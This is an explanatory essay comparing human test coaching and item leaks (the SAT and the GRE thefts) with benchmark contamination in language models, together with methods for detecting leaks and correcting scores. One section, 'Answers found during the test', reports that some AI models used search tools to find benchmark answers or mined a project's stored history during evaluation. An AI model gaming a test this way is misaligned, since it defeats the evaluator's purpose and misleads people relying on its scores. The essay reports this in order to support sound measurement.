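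These results suggest that much of the gain comes from tricks and narrow practice, and that little of it carries over to other tests. A school choosing a course would be wrong to rely heavily on these results, though, because the courses that taught test-taking skills differed from the rest in other ways, and four is a small number of studies.

### Training on the test task

AI developers also coach their models for benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks in deciding how to train a model. Unlike leakage, this can happen without training on the benchmark's own items. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or rewrite ordinary text to look more like questions. Others try several mixtures of data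 and keep whichever does best on benchmarks. Reports on new models began to mention such practices in late 2023.

Comparing coached models with uncoached ones raises the same selection problem as the SAT studies. It is also harder to tell which models were coached, because developers rarely disclose their training data, while students can at least say whether they took a course. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore coached all the models instead of looking for uncoached ones.

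They began with 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, and split them into those from before and after November 2023. Newer models may do better simply because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

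Here A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c is the amount of compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy climbs from there. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems.

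Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the material three times before taking the benchmark again. The newer models' lead then disappeared on both tests. Older models improved greatly, often from the level of guessing, while newer ones gained comparatively little, as one would expect if they had already done most of the practice.

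The method relies on diminishing returns, because a model that has practised before still ends up with more practice in total. Suppose that t units of practice add 20 × (1 − e⁻ᵗ) points. A model with one unit then leads a model with none by 12.6 points. After five more units each, both are close to the maximum of 20 and the lead is less than 0.1 points. If every unit of practice added the same number of points, the lead would not shrink. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume diminishing returns, and take the older models' catching up as some evidence for this.

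They also tried to produce the lead artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups closed the gap. In another experiment they changed only the question format. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under that method. They had a large lead when the same answers were listed as lettered options, as in MMLU, and fine-tuning removed it again. Memorised items cannot easily explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models were better at choosing among lettered options, which does not necessarily mean they knew more.

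This effect has no real parallel among SAT takers, who have answered multiple-choice questions for years before they are coached. A base model may have seen few such questions, so a little practice can reveal much knowledge that its earlier score did not reflect. For the same reason, small models that have not been coached can wrongly appear incapable. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, but after 64,000 practice examples they needed only about a sixteenth as much pretraining to do so.

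Coaching also changed how models ranked. After all 56 models were given the same practice, their GSM8K rankings shifted by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved by 21. The apparent gain in accuracy for a given amount of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

### Extensions and limits

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 chat models, and the newer ones again lost their lead. They also repeated it with five newer benchmarks, reusing the original practice material without adapting it.

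| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, as a share of the gap between best and worst model | Lead after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | None detectable |
| MMLU | 15.3% | None detectable |
| GPQA (science knowledge) | 14.5% | 0.2 points or less |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 13.7% | 2.4 points, still significant |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 12.1% | 0.2 points or less |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 10.0% | A third smaller, still significant |
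| BBH (reasoning) | 9.7% | 1.5 points, not significant |

GPQA's makers restrict access to its items, and MuSR was new, so leaks probably did not cause the lead on either benchmark. Keeping items secret evidently does not stop developers from coaching models for the task. The results for MMLU-Pro suggest practice has to match the test closely. Its questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the options to four, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

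*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) had a different aim but bears on the method. It covers models trained to predict the next step in a business process. With the same training data, Qwen-3 models showed no overall advantage over GPT-2 models of similar size, although GPT-2 is several years older. The sample was small.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments, to predict what people would choose. Afterwards, larger models were barely better than smaller ones on Psych-101, with advantages of 0.014 and 0.026 on the study's scale. On experiments outside the training data, the advantages were still 0.104 and 0.172. Models that score about the same on a test after equal coaching may therefore differ in ability, and that test may not reveal the difference.

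A similar doubt applies to GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as familiarise it with the task. If so, fine-tuning all the models equally removes part of a real difference in ability along with the unfair advantage. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because the change of format isolates the skill the newer models had practised.

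The method also takes far more computation than ordinary testing. Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with 400 for running the benchmarks. It requires suitable practice material, which may not exist outside a developer's own collection, and the ability to train the model, which the makers of closed models may not grant. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the lead is limited evidence about today's models.

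### When practice counts as learning

A developer could fairly object that there is nothing wrong with training a model to answer questions and solve mathematics problems, since people want models that can do both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that the practice is legitimate. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers let every athlete do.

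Whether the higher score is misleading depends on what it is used to claim. The coached score, not an adjusted one, is the right one for claiming that a model will do well on multiple-choice questions as it stands. But a lead that disappears when the lettered options are removed doesn't support the claim that one model knows more medicine than another. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should care more about how the candidates compare after equal practice, because that is closer to how it will use them.

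The same holds for the SAT, which is meant to predict how students will do at college. That prediction stays accurate if coaching improves a student's college work as much as the score. Marron's students did worse at the academy than their scores predicted, so some of their score gain had not carried over to their academic work.

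## Knowing the questions in advance

Coached students have practised the kinds of question a test favours, whereas students with item preknowledge have seen some of the actual items or their answers. Preknowledge can let students earn marks on those items without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It became much easier to get in the 1990s, when test makers began moving tests to computers and using the same items for months at a time.

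### Two leaks from the GRE

Many American graduate schools require the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). In the early 1990s its paper version ran four times a year, with new questions each time. The computer version, which ETS introduced in November 1993, ran almost every day. It was adaptive, meaning the computer chose each question from a pool based on the student's earlier answers.

In late 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the computer version once each and memorize the questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), they recalled 70% to 80% of them. Kaplan showed the list only to ETS, which halted computer testing for the last week of December while it arranged to show each question to fewer students. ETS had no evidence that anyone's score had been affected.

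The employees didn't need exceptional memories. If each of the 20 had brought back a random 6.7% of the pool, together they would have covered 75% of it, since 1 − 0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.75. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on documents from the copyright suit that ETS then brought against Kaplan, reports that they brought back parts of 200 questions. If that was three-quarters of the pool, each employee would have needed to remember only about 18 questions.

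The same documents show that ETS used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994, although two of its test developers had warned a year before the launch that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. ETS's president said in her deposition that the tests given to the Kaplan staff had overlapped a great deal. The overlap made the leak worse, because the staff were most likely to memorise the questions that the computer chose most often, and later students were likely to get those questions too.

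*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) studied this risk under three methods of choosing items. It found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a pool of items came into use. The most vulnerable method picks the item that would reveal most about the student's ability, but limits how often any one item appears.

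The second leak did affect scores. In 2002 ETS announced that students in East Asia had been posting memorised GRE questions, sometimes with answers, on Chinese and Korean websites. Wheeler (2002), in *ETS Says GRE Scores From China, South Korea, and Taiwan Are Suspect*, reports that towards the end of a question pool's use, average verbal scores rose by as much as 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea and Taiwan, on a scale of 200 to 800. ETS had checked 40 countries and found a significant rise only in the places these websites served, the chairwoman of the GRE board told CBS News in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*.

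The standard deviation of verbal scores was about 120 in 1992, according to NCES's *Scores on Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and subject matter tests*. A rise of 100 points is therefore about d = 0.8, more than three times the average gain from retaking a cognitive test. The 100-point rise is also an average over everyone who sat the test in China at that time, including students who never visited the websites. If half of the test-takers visited them and the other half gained nothing, the visitors gained an average of 200 points. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that officials did not know what share had used the websites.

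Scores on the quantitative and analytical sections did not rise. ETS said this was because students in the region already did so well on them that cheating could add little. Graduate deans had themselves noticed that some applicants with high verbal scores knew little English. They could not tell which high scores were honest, so they also suspected students who had earned theirs. ETS withdrew the computer version in the region from October 2002 and went back to paper forms, using each form only once.

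### How much a leak adds to a score

The effect of a leak depends on how much of the test has leaked and how much the leak helps. Let c be the share of a test's items that the test taker has seen in advance, p the score on unseen items and m the score on leaked ones. Then

expected score = (1 − c)p + cm

Suppose a test taker would get 60% on unseen items and 95% on leaked ones, and 20% of the test has leaked. The expected score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. The score inflation is c(m − p), where c is the fraction of the test that leaked, m is the score on leaked items, and p is the score on unseen items. Here it is 0.2 × 35 = 7 points.

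A leak helps weak test takers most. With the same leak, someone who would score 90% without it gains only 1 point. If everyone sees the leaked items, two people who would otherwise score 60% and 80% will score 67% and 83%, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If only the weaker one sees them, 57% of the test would have to leak for the two to score the same.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are as difficult as the rest. If they are harder, so that our test taker would have answered only 30% of them correctly without the leak, the inflation is 0.2 × (95 − 30) = 13 points. The inflation can also be close to zero, because people forget what they have read and an answer posted on a website may be wrong.

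You can't tell from the total score which of these has happened. A score of 67% could come from a true 67% with no leaked items, a true 60% with a fifth of the items leaked, or a true 53% with a third leaked. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, considers it very difficult to detect inflation in one person's score systematically, though statisticians can sometimes find signs of it in the pattern of answers.

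### Putting copies of a test into the training data

Researchers can control how many times a language model sees a test during training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 and 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. The models had to write out their solutions, whereas most earlier experiments had used multiple-choice or classification tests, in which a model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones.

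Scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models when the training data contained up to 10 copies of the test material, but rose sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

The researchers then made two new versions of the test. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the other changed only the numbers. Every model, contaminated or not, scored between 0% and 0.04% on both. The contaminated models had memorised particular texts and learned no usable mathematics from them. In the formula, p was practically zero and the whole score came from m.

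Scores are a coarse measure, so Schaeffer and colleagues also tracked the loss on the correct solutions, which is lower the more probability a model gives to each successive token. They fitted the usual equation for how loss falls with computing power C:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible error, the level that loss approaches as computing power grows without limit. It was 3.594 for models trained on clean data and 0.035 for those trained with 316 copies. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the equation holds, one copy lowers loss more than unlimited extra training on clean data would. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a curve fitted to five small model sizes, and a single copy did not improve the scores.

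Training on more new data can undo some of the effect. The models had first trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. When the researchers added new data, up to 16 times the original amount in total, loss on the test fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the extra data diluted the copies of the test.

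Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, and raised it for those that had seen more. The contaminated models usually improved on altered problems while forgetting the memorised solutions, but the forgetting outweighed the improvement. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a model has forgotten memorised answers and gained some ability.

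Scores also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

A memorised solution is fragile because one wrong token can take the model off the remembered text. If the chance of staying on it were 99% at every token, a model would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. But that chance rises as the model gets further into the text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token number t is roughly E + A × t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. The chance of reciting the whole text is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is well above zero,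 the sum grows in step with the length, and long recitations almost always fail. If E is near zero and α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, so the model can recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, which can stop the sum from levelling off.

### From small models to large ones

We can't apply the threshold of about 100 copies to leading models. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest's. Commercial models train on far more text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens. In a run of that size, 100 copies would be around 0.0005% of the data. Soofi S was also trained on about 850 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and extra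 training of that kind weakened the effect of contamination in the experiment.

On the other hand, larger models memorised more from the same number of copies, and leading models have far more than 344 million parameters. This experiment cannot show which effect is larger. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may shift with scale.

The more important limit is that the small models had no mathematical ability to combine with the leaked material. A capable model may need only a hint, such as which method works or what the final answer should look like, and can work out the rest without reciting 400 tokens. Such a hint might well still help after rewording or at a higher temperature, so passing those checks is weaker evidence of a clean score for a strong model than for these small ones.

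### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The fullest account of contamination in leading models concerns SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark whose tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the bug. It isn't shown the tests that decide whether it has passed. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

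OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500. It then became a standard measure for new models. By early 2026, the best score had risen only slightly in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

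At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. The remaining 7 had other faults. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so serious flaws are probably much less common in the other 362.

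One flawed task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original repair added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the task description does not mention. A programmer who fixes the problem correctly but calls the function something else will fail. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original repair fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

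Prior exposure helps more on tasks with flaws like these than on sound tasks. A good programmer can pass a sound task without having seen the repair, so if p is already 95%, a leak can add almost nothing. On the pylint task, p is close to zero because a newcomer would have to guess the function's name. Someone who remembers the repair can pass easily, so a leak can add nearly the whole mark. As models improve, they fail fewer sound tasks, and flawed tasks make up a growing share of those they still fail. Further gains in the score must therefore come increasingly from the tasks where exposure matters most.

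The benchmark seems to have reached that stage. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If every flawed task is impossible without prior exposure and the unaudited tasks are sound, a model with no exposure that solved all the other tasks would score about 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that score.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. One task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the statement that this parameter was probably introduced around Django 4.1, which is correct.

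That information was in Django's public release notes, so the model could have learned it without exposure to the benchmark. A programmer who follows Django closely might have known it too. The information still revealed part of the answer to a test meant to measure skill at repairing code. OpenAI did not establish how many of the 31 successes came from exposure and how many from good guesses.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could not have learned from the conversation, and it could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much new information the questioned model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases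 to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then read the examples they published.

All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks, though the published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the gist of the description and the complete repair, down to the line numbers, which is hard to explain without exposure. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description about a missing username and wrote the original repair exactly, including a check for a missing password that the fragment had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the repair had deleted those lines, so they had already been in the project's public code. This example is better evidence of exposure to the project than of exposure to the solution.

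OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could reproduce. It reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figures. The audit therefore shows contamination in models from three leading companies, but it provides neither c nor m, so nobody can use it to correct a published score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too.

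### Reworded questions

Rewording the test eliminated the gain in the small-model experiment. A July 2026 case raises the opposite question of whether a model can improve its score on the original test by training on reworded items.

A German research consortium built Soofi S, an open model with 31.6 billion parameters. Late in training, the developers added a dataset called QA-base, which was meant to hold paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. Developers often include such material, which would ordinarily count as training on the test task. Benchmark makers usually divide their questions into a training part, which anyone may use, and a test part. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has only a test part, but the website that hosts it labels that part "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the GPQA test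 questions.

People outside the project found the paraphrased GPQA questions soon after the release, because the consortium had published its data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had already reported that Soofi S led a model of identical design by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages of all 16 models without them.

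During the phase of training that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more of its 198 questions. It is unknown how much of that rise came from the leak. Scores on other tests also rose over the same period, by 9.0 points on the science and technology part of MMLU and by 18.3 points on a programming test, and the GPQA score had no sudden jump. Droste and colleagues say that slow inflation of this kind is impossible to tell from real improvement by watching the scores.

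Still, the final score limits how large the leak's effect can have been. The model was trained on the whole test, so c was close to 1 and the 43.4% is an estimate of m, far below the 95% in the worked example. Paraphrases scattered thinly through a huge body of text evidently did not give the model a usable answer key. If the training also made the model better at science, as the other tests suggest, the leak added less than 11 points.

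A leak of this size would be harder to notice in the best models, because their scores have little room to rise. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed several models at about 95% on 1 September 2026.

The consortium has since started checking every dataset against a list of parts that are safe to train on, and searching its training data for word sequences that also occur in its benchmarks. The search works well on copied text but can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation, which is what QA-base contained, so the list is the better protection against a repeat.

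### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web or run programs may find answers that were never in its training data. NIST, the American standards agency, described several cases in late 2025. Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, some models searched the project's stored history and found information about later versions of the code.

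NIST counts any such shortcut as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke an explicit instruction. This makes sense for measurement, since the score is equally misleading either way. Shortcuts also affect comparisons between models, because a model that does the task as intended will score lower than one that looks for the answer key.

A model that looks up answers during a test is most like a person who smuggles a phone into an exam. The formula still applies, but c now depends on what the model can access during the test. An evaluator can reduce c by cutting off access, but this doesn't remove answers the model learned in training. A model with internet access may also find a benchmark's answers online, even if the benchmark was published after the model's training ended.

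### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person remembers only a few questions from a test. Kaplan needed 20 people to collect most of one GRE pool, and the students in East Asia relied on many others to post what they remembered. Each reader then had to memorise the material before the exam. A benchmark file, by contrast, already contains every question, and one copy can reach every model whose developer trains on it. Anyone who used QA-base before the consortium corrected it would have received the GPQA questions without downloading GPQA.

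ETS could also see that something was wrong in China because scores had not jumped in most of the other countries it checked. When OpenAI probed models from three rival companies, it found signs of exposure in all of them, so none could serve as an uncontaminated comparison for the others. ETS could discard a stolen pool of questions and write new ones. But a public benchmark usually stays in use for years while discussions of its items and their solutions accumulate on the web, and each new model trains on a later copy.

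Unlike the students who visited the websites, a developer may not know that its model was trained on test questions. The Soofi consortium followed the model's GPQA score throughout that phase of training and noticed nothing unusual until outsiders read its training data. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data.

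## Detecting prior exposure and correcting the score

To detect a leak, testing programmes look for items that suddenly become easier, correct answers that come too quickly, and people who do much better on old items than on new ones. AI researchers make similar comparisons. Unlike examiners, they can also search the training data, if the developer publishes them, and measure the probability that a model assigns to the text of a question.

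### Items that become easier

The GRE and TOEFL reuse items because writing new ones all the time is expensive, as Wang (2016) explains. The programme therefore knows how many people answered each item correctly in the past. A rise in that figure doesn't prove a leak, since the later test takers may simply be more able. Programmes separate the two explanations with item response theory (IRT), which gives the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability and the item's properties. A common version is

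P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test takers. A more able group will find every item easier, by amounts that the formula predicts. A leaked item becomes easier than predicted while the others do not.

*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) models a leak as a change point, an unknown date after which some test takers know the item. It assumes that these test takers always answer the item correctly and are no more or less able than anyone else. If a share k of test takers know the item, the success rate rises from P to k + (1 − k)P. If 60% would normally answer correctly, a leak to one test taker in ten raises the rate to 64%.

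With 1,000 people at a sitting, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a 4-point rise stands out. With 100 people, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the same rise is hard to detect from one sitting. Programmes can then combine results across sittings with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each sitting, they take the excess over the predicted rate, in standard errors, subtract a small allowance for chance, and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. Here, a 4-point rise gives an average excess of 0.8 standard errors per sitting. With an allowance of 0.4 and an alarm threshold of 4, the alarm would typically sound after about ten sittings, by which time a thousand people have taken the item.

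An alarm shows that the item has changed, but not why. Schools may have started teaching the topic, or it may have been in the news.

### Correct answers that come too fast

Computerised tests also record how long each answer takes. A fast answer alone is weak evidence of prior exposure, because people who guess also answer quickly. In *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, van der Linden and Belov therefore count only the correct answers among test takers whose times on an item look suspicious.

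Suppose 40 people answered an item suspiciously fast, and each had an even chance of getting it right without help. About 20 of them should be correct, give or take 3. If 32 are correct, chance is a poor explanation and the item has probably leaked. The real calculation allows for each person having a different chance of success. Paper tests usually don't record response times, so their makers must rely on the answers alone.

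### Secure items against suspect items

A testing programme can try to identify people who had seen the items by comparing each person's performance on different items. Zhan Shu proposed the best-known model for this, the deterministic gated IRT model, in a 2010 dissertation, and Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013) developed it in *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*.

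The investigator begins by sorting the items into secure ones, which few people can have seen, and suspect ones. The model then gives each person two abilities. The true ability, θ, governs answers to secure items. A second value, θ*, governs answers to suspect items, but only for people with preknowledge. With f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the chance of a correct answer is

- secure item: f(θ − b)
- suspect item, gate closed: f(θ − b)
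- suspect item, gate open: f(θ* − b)

The gate is open when a person's θ* is higher than their θ. Suppose all the items have difficulty 0, and someone answers 50% of the secure items and 88% of the suspect ones correctly. Their θ, estimated from the secure items, is 0, and their θ*, estimated from the suspect items, is about 2. An honest person with θ = 0 has an expected score of 50% on both sets.

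By chance, about half of honest people will do slightly better on the suspect items than on the others. Shu and colleagues therefore use a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible values of both abilities, and the investigator flags a person only if θ* is higher in nearly all of the draws.

On a shorter test, the gap between a person's scores on secure items and on items that may have leaked must be larger to indicate prior exposure. Suppose a test has 30 secure items and 20 suspect ones, and a person would get 60% on either set without a leak. The gap between the two percentages then has a standard error of 14 points. To flag only 1% of honest people, an investigator must ignore gaps below about 33 points, and would therefore miss most people who gained 20 points from a leak.

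Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false accusations when few people cheat. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test takers had preknowledge and the method catches 120 of them. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest ones, so 45% of the people it flags are innocent.

The items can also be sorted incorrectly. According to *Advancing test security*, most detection methods need the leaked items identified beforehand and do much worse when that list is wrong or incomplete. The study proposes a model that simultaneously looks for the leaked items and the people who knew them. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) takes the same approach, but its method attributes every departure from the expected pattern to preknowledge. If the suspect items happen to contain more geometry, an honest student who is good at geometry will look like a cheat. Data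 from before any leak can show whether the expected pattern is right, but the study still recommends checking flagged cases against other evidence.

### Four tests for language models

A language model produces a memorised token about as fast as any other, so response times don't help detect prior exposure. The main alternatives require the investigator to have different kinds of access.

| Method | Input | Computation | Access needed | Effect of paraphrasing |
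|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Benchmark items and training text | Share of word sequences in common | Training data | Misses most paraphrases |
| Likelihood test | Text of each item | How probable the model finds its tokens | Token probabilities | Signal weakens |
| Order test | The whole benchmark file | Probability of the published order against shuffled ones | Token probabilities | Signal weakens, and vanishes if the order is lost |
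| Reference comparison | The benchmark and a set of similar items | Score on the benchmark against the score that the similar items predict | Answers only | Misses it if the similar items are paraphrases too |

In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer, the robotics team of the carmaker Xpeng, searched for five-word sequences shared by its pretraining data and the benchmarks, giving rare words more weight. The team's contamination score was 0.75 × the overlap with the question + 0.25 × the overlap with the answer. They counted an item as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5. A document containing the whole question but no answer scores only 0.75, so catching it depends on the manual checks they used for borderline cases. They also searched by meaning, which can catch paraphrases, but only in the much smaller fine-tuning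 data, so a paraphrase in the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data could easily have got through. Missed paraphrases matter because *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that models trained on paraphrased questions scored higher on the originals.

Likelihood tests need no training data. One of the best known, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, and memorised text contains fewer. But a plainly worded question can also contain few such words, even if the model has never seen it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that seen and unseen texts are hard to separate this way in modern models, and that small changes of wording can change the result. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark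 Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors. Likelihood tests at first ranked a seen question above an unseen one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but did so less often after further training.

### Why the order of the questions matters

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a way to limit false accusations of contamination. Most benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, however easy or familiar the individual questions are. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

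To test for contamination, researchers can divide a benchmark file into sections. For each section, they compute the model's log-probability of the text in its published order and subtract the average for many random shuffles of the same items. If the model hasn't seen the file, these differences should average zero, so a t-test can show whether the observed average is too high to be chance. If 50 sections have an average difference of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 4, then t = 1.2 / (4 / √50) ≈ 2.1. An uncontaminated model would produce a value at least that high about 2% of the time.

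This guarantee depends on the published order being arbitrary. If the benchmark's makers sorted the items by topic or difficulty, a clean model could also assign a higher probability to that order. The test also misses contamination when the model was trained on the items in a different order. For example, the GPQA paraphrases in Soofi S's training data were scattered, so there would have been little order to detect. A positive result applies to the file as a whole and doesn't show which items the model can answer from memory.

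### Comparing a benchmark with its near-copies

The reference comparison is the closest to the gated model because it compares performance on suspect items with performance on safer ones. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used three kinds of safer item: reworded questions, newly generated questions of the same type, and a different benchmark for the same task (MathQA for GSM8K). They used a group of reference models to learn what original score normally accompanies a given score on the alternative. If models that score 55% on the alternative usually score 60% on the original, a model that scores 55% on the alternative and 72% on the original is 12 points above its expected score.

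Unlike the other three methods, this one gives an estimate in points. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the reference models, which may themselves be contaminated, and of the alternative items.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested the approach in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They used answers published by the *ConStat* researchers from 47 public models and from versions of Llama-2 that those researchers had contaminated on purpose. Xiao and Cheng took each model's score on the original items minus its score on the paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. The second subtraction is essential because paraphrasing can make items harder. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models lost about 21 points this way.

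Models trained on the original test items had an average corrected gap of 18.7 points, while two control models trained only on legitimate practice questions had a gap of −1.2. The method detected five or six of the eight models in each group trained on original items. It detected none of the eight trained on paraphrases, whose gap was −9.1 because they did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated items did detect these models, with a gap of 33.4 points.

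Scoring the public models on paraphrases instead of originals barely changed their ranking. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely reorders models. Their claim about order is well supported for these models, all from 2024 or earlier, but they rely on other research to show that contamination raises scores, because their method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally.

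### When detectors disagree

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on the same benchmarks. Earlier studies had flagged all seven models they examined for contamination on Flores, a translation test. Uppadhyay and colleagues applied STAMP, which compares each original item with nine paraphrases, to seven more recent models, and it flagged 1.2% of the model-language combinations. That result gives no sign of contamination, since STAMP's threshold should flag about 5% of clean cases by chance.

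Another way to detect prior exposure is a quiz that names the benchmark and asks the model to pick a question's original wording from among altered versions. Changing only the benchmark's name for the same 100 questions moved one model's recognition rate by 1 point and another's by 23, so a model may be responding to a famous name as much as to the question.

Few developers run any such checks. Of 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, 87% came with no contamination analysis.

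### The Silicon Bureaucracy audit

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect contamination using only a model's answers to the original benchmark. They gave 12 models 100 multiple-choice questions. In the control condition, one copy of the model restated the question as fully as it could, and a second copy answered from that restatement without seeing the original. In the other conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted useful information, reworded the question and added irrelevant material. The answering copy received all the damaged versions together.

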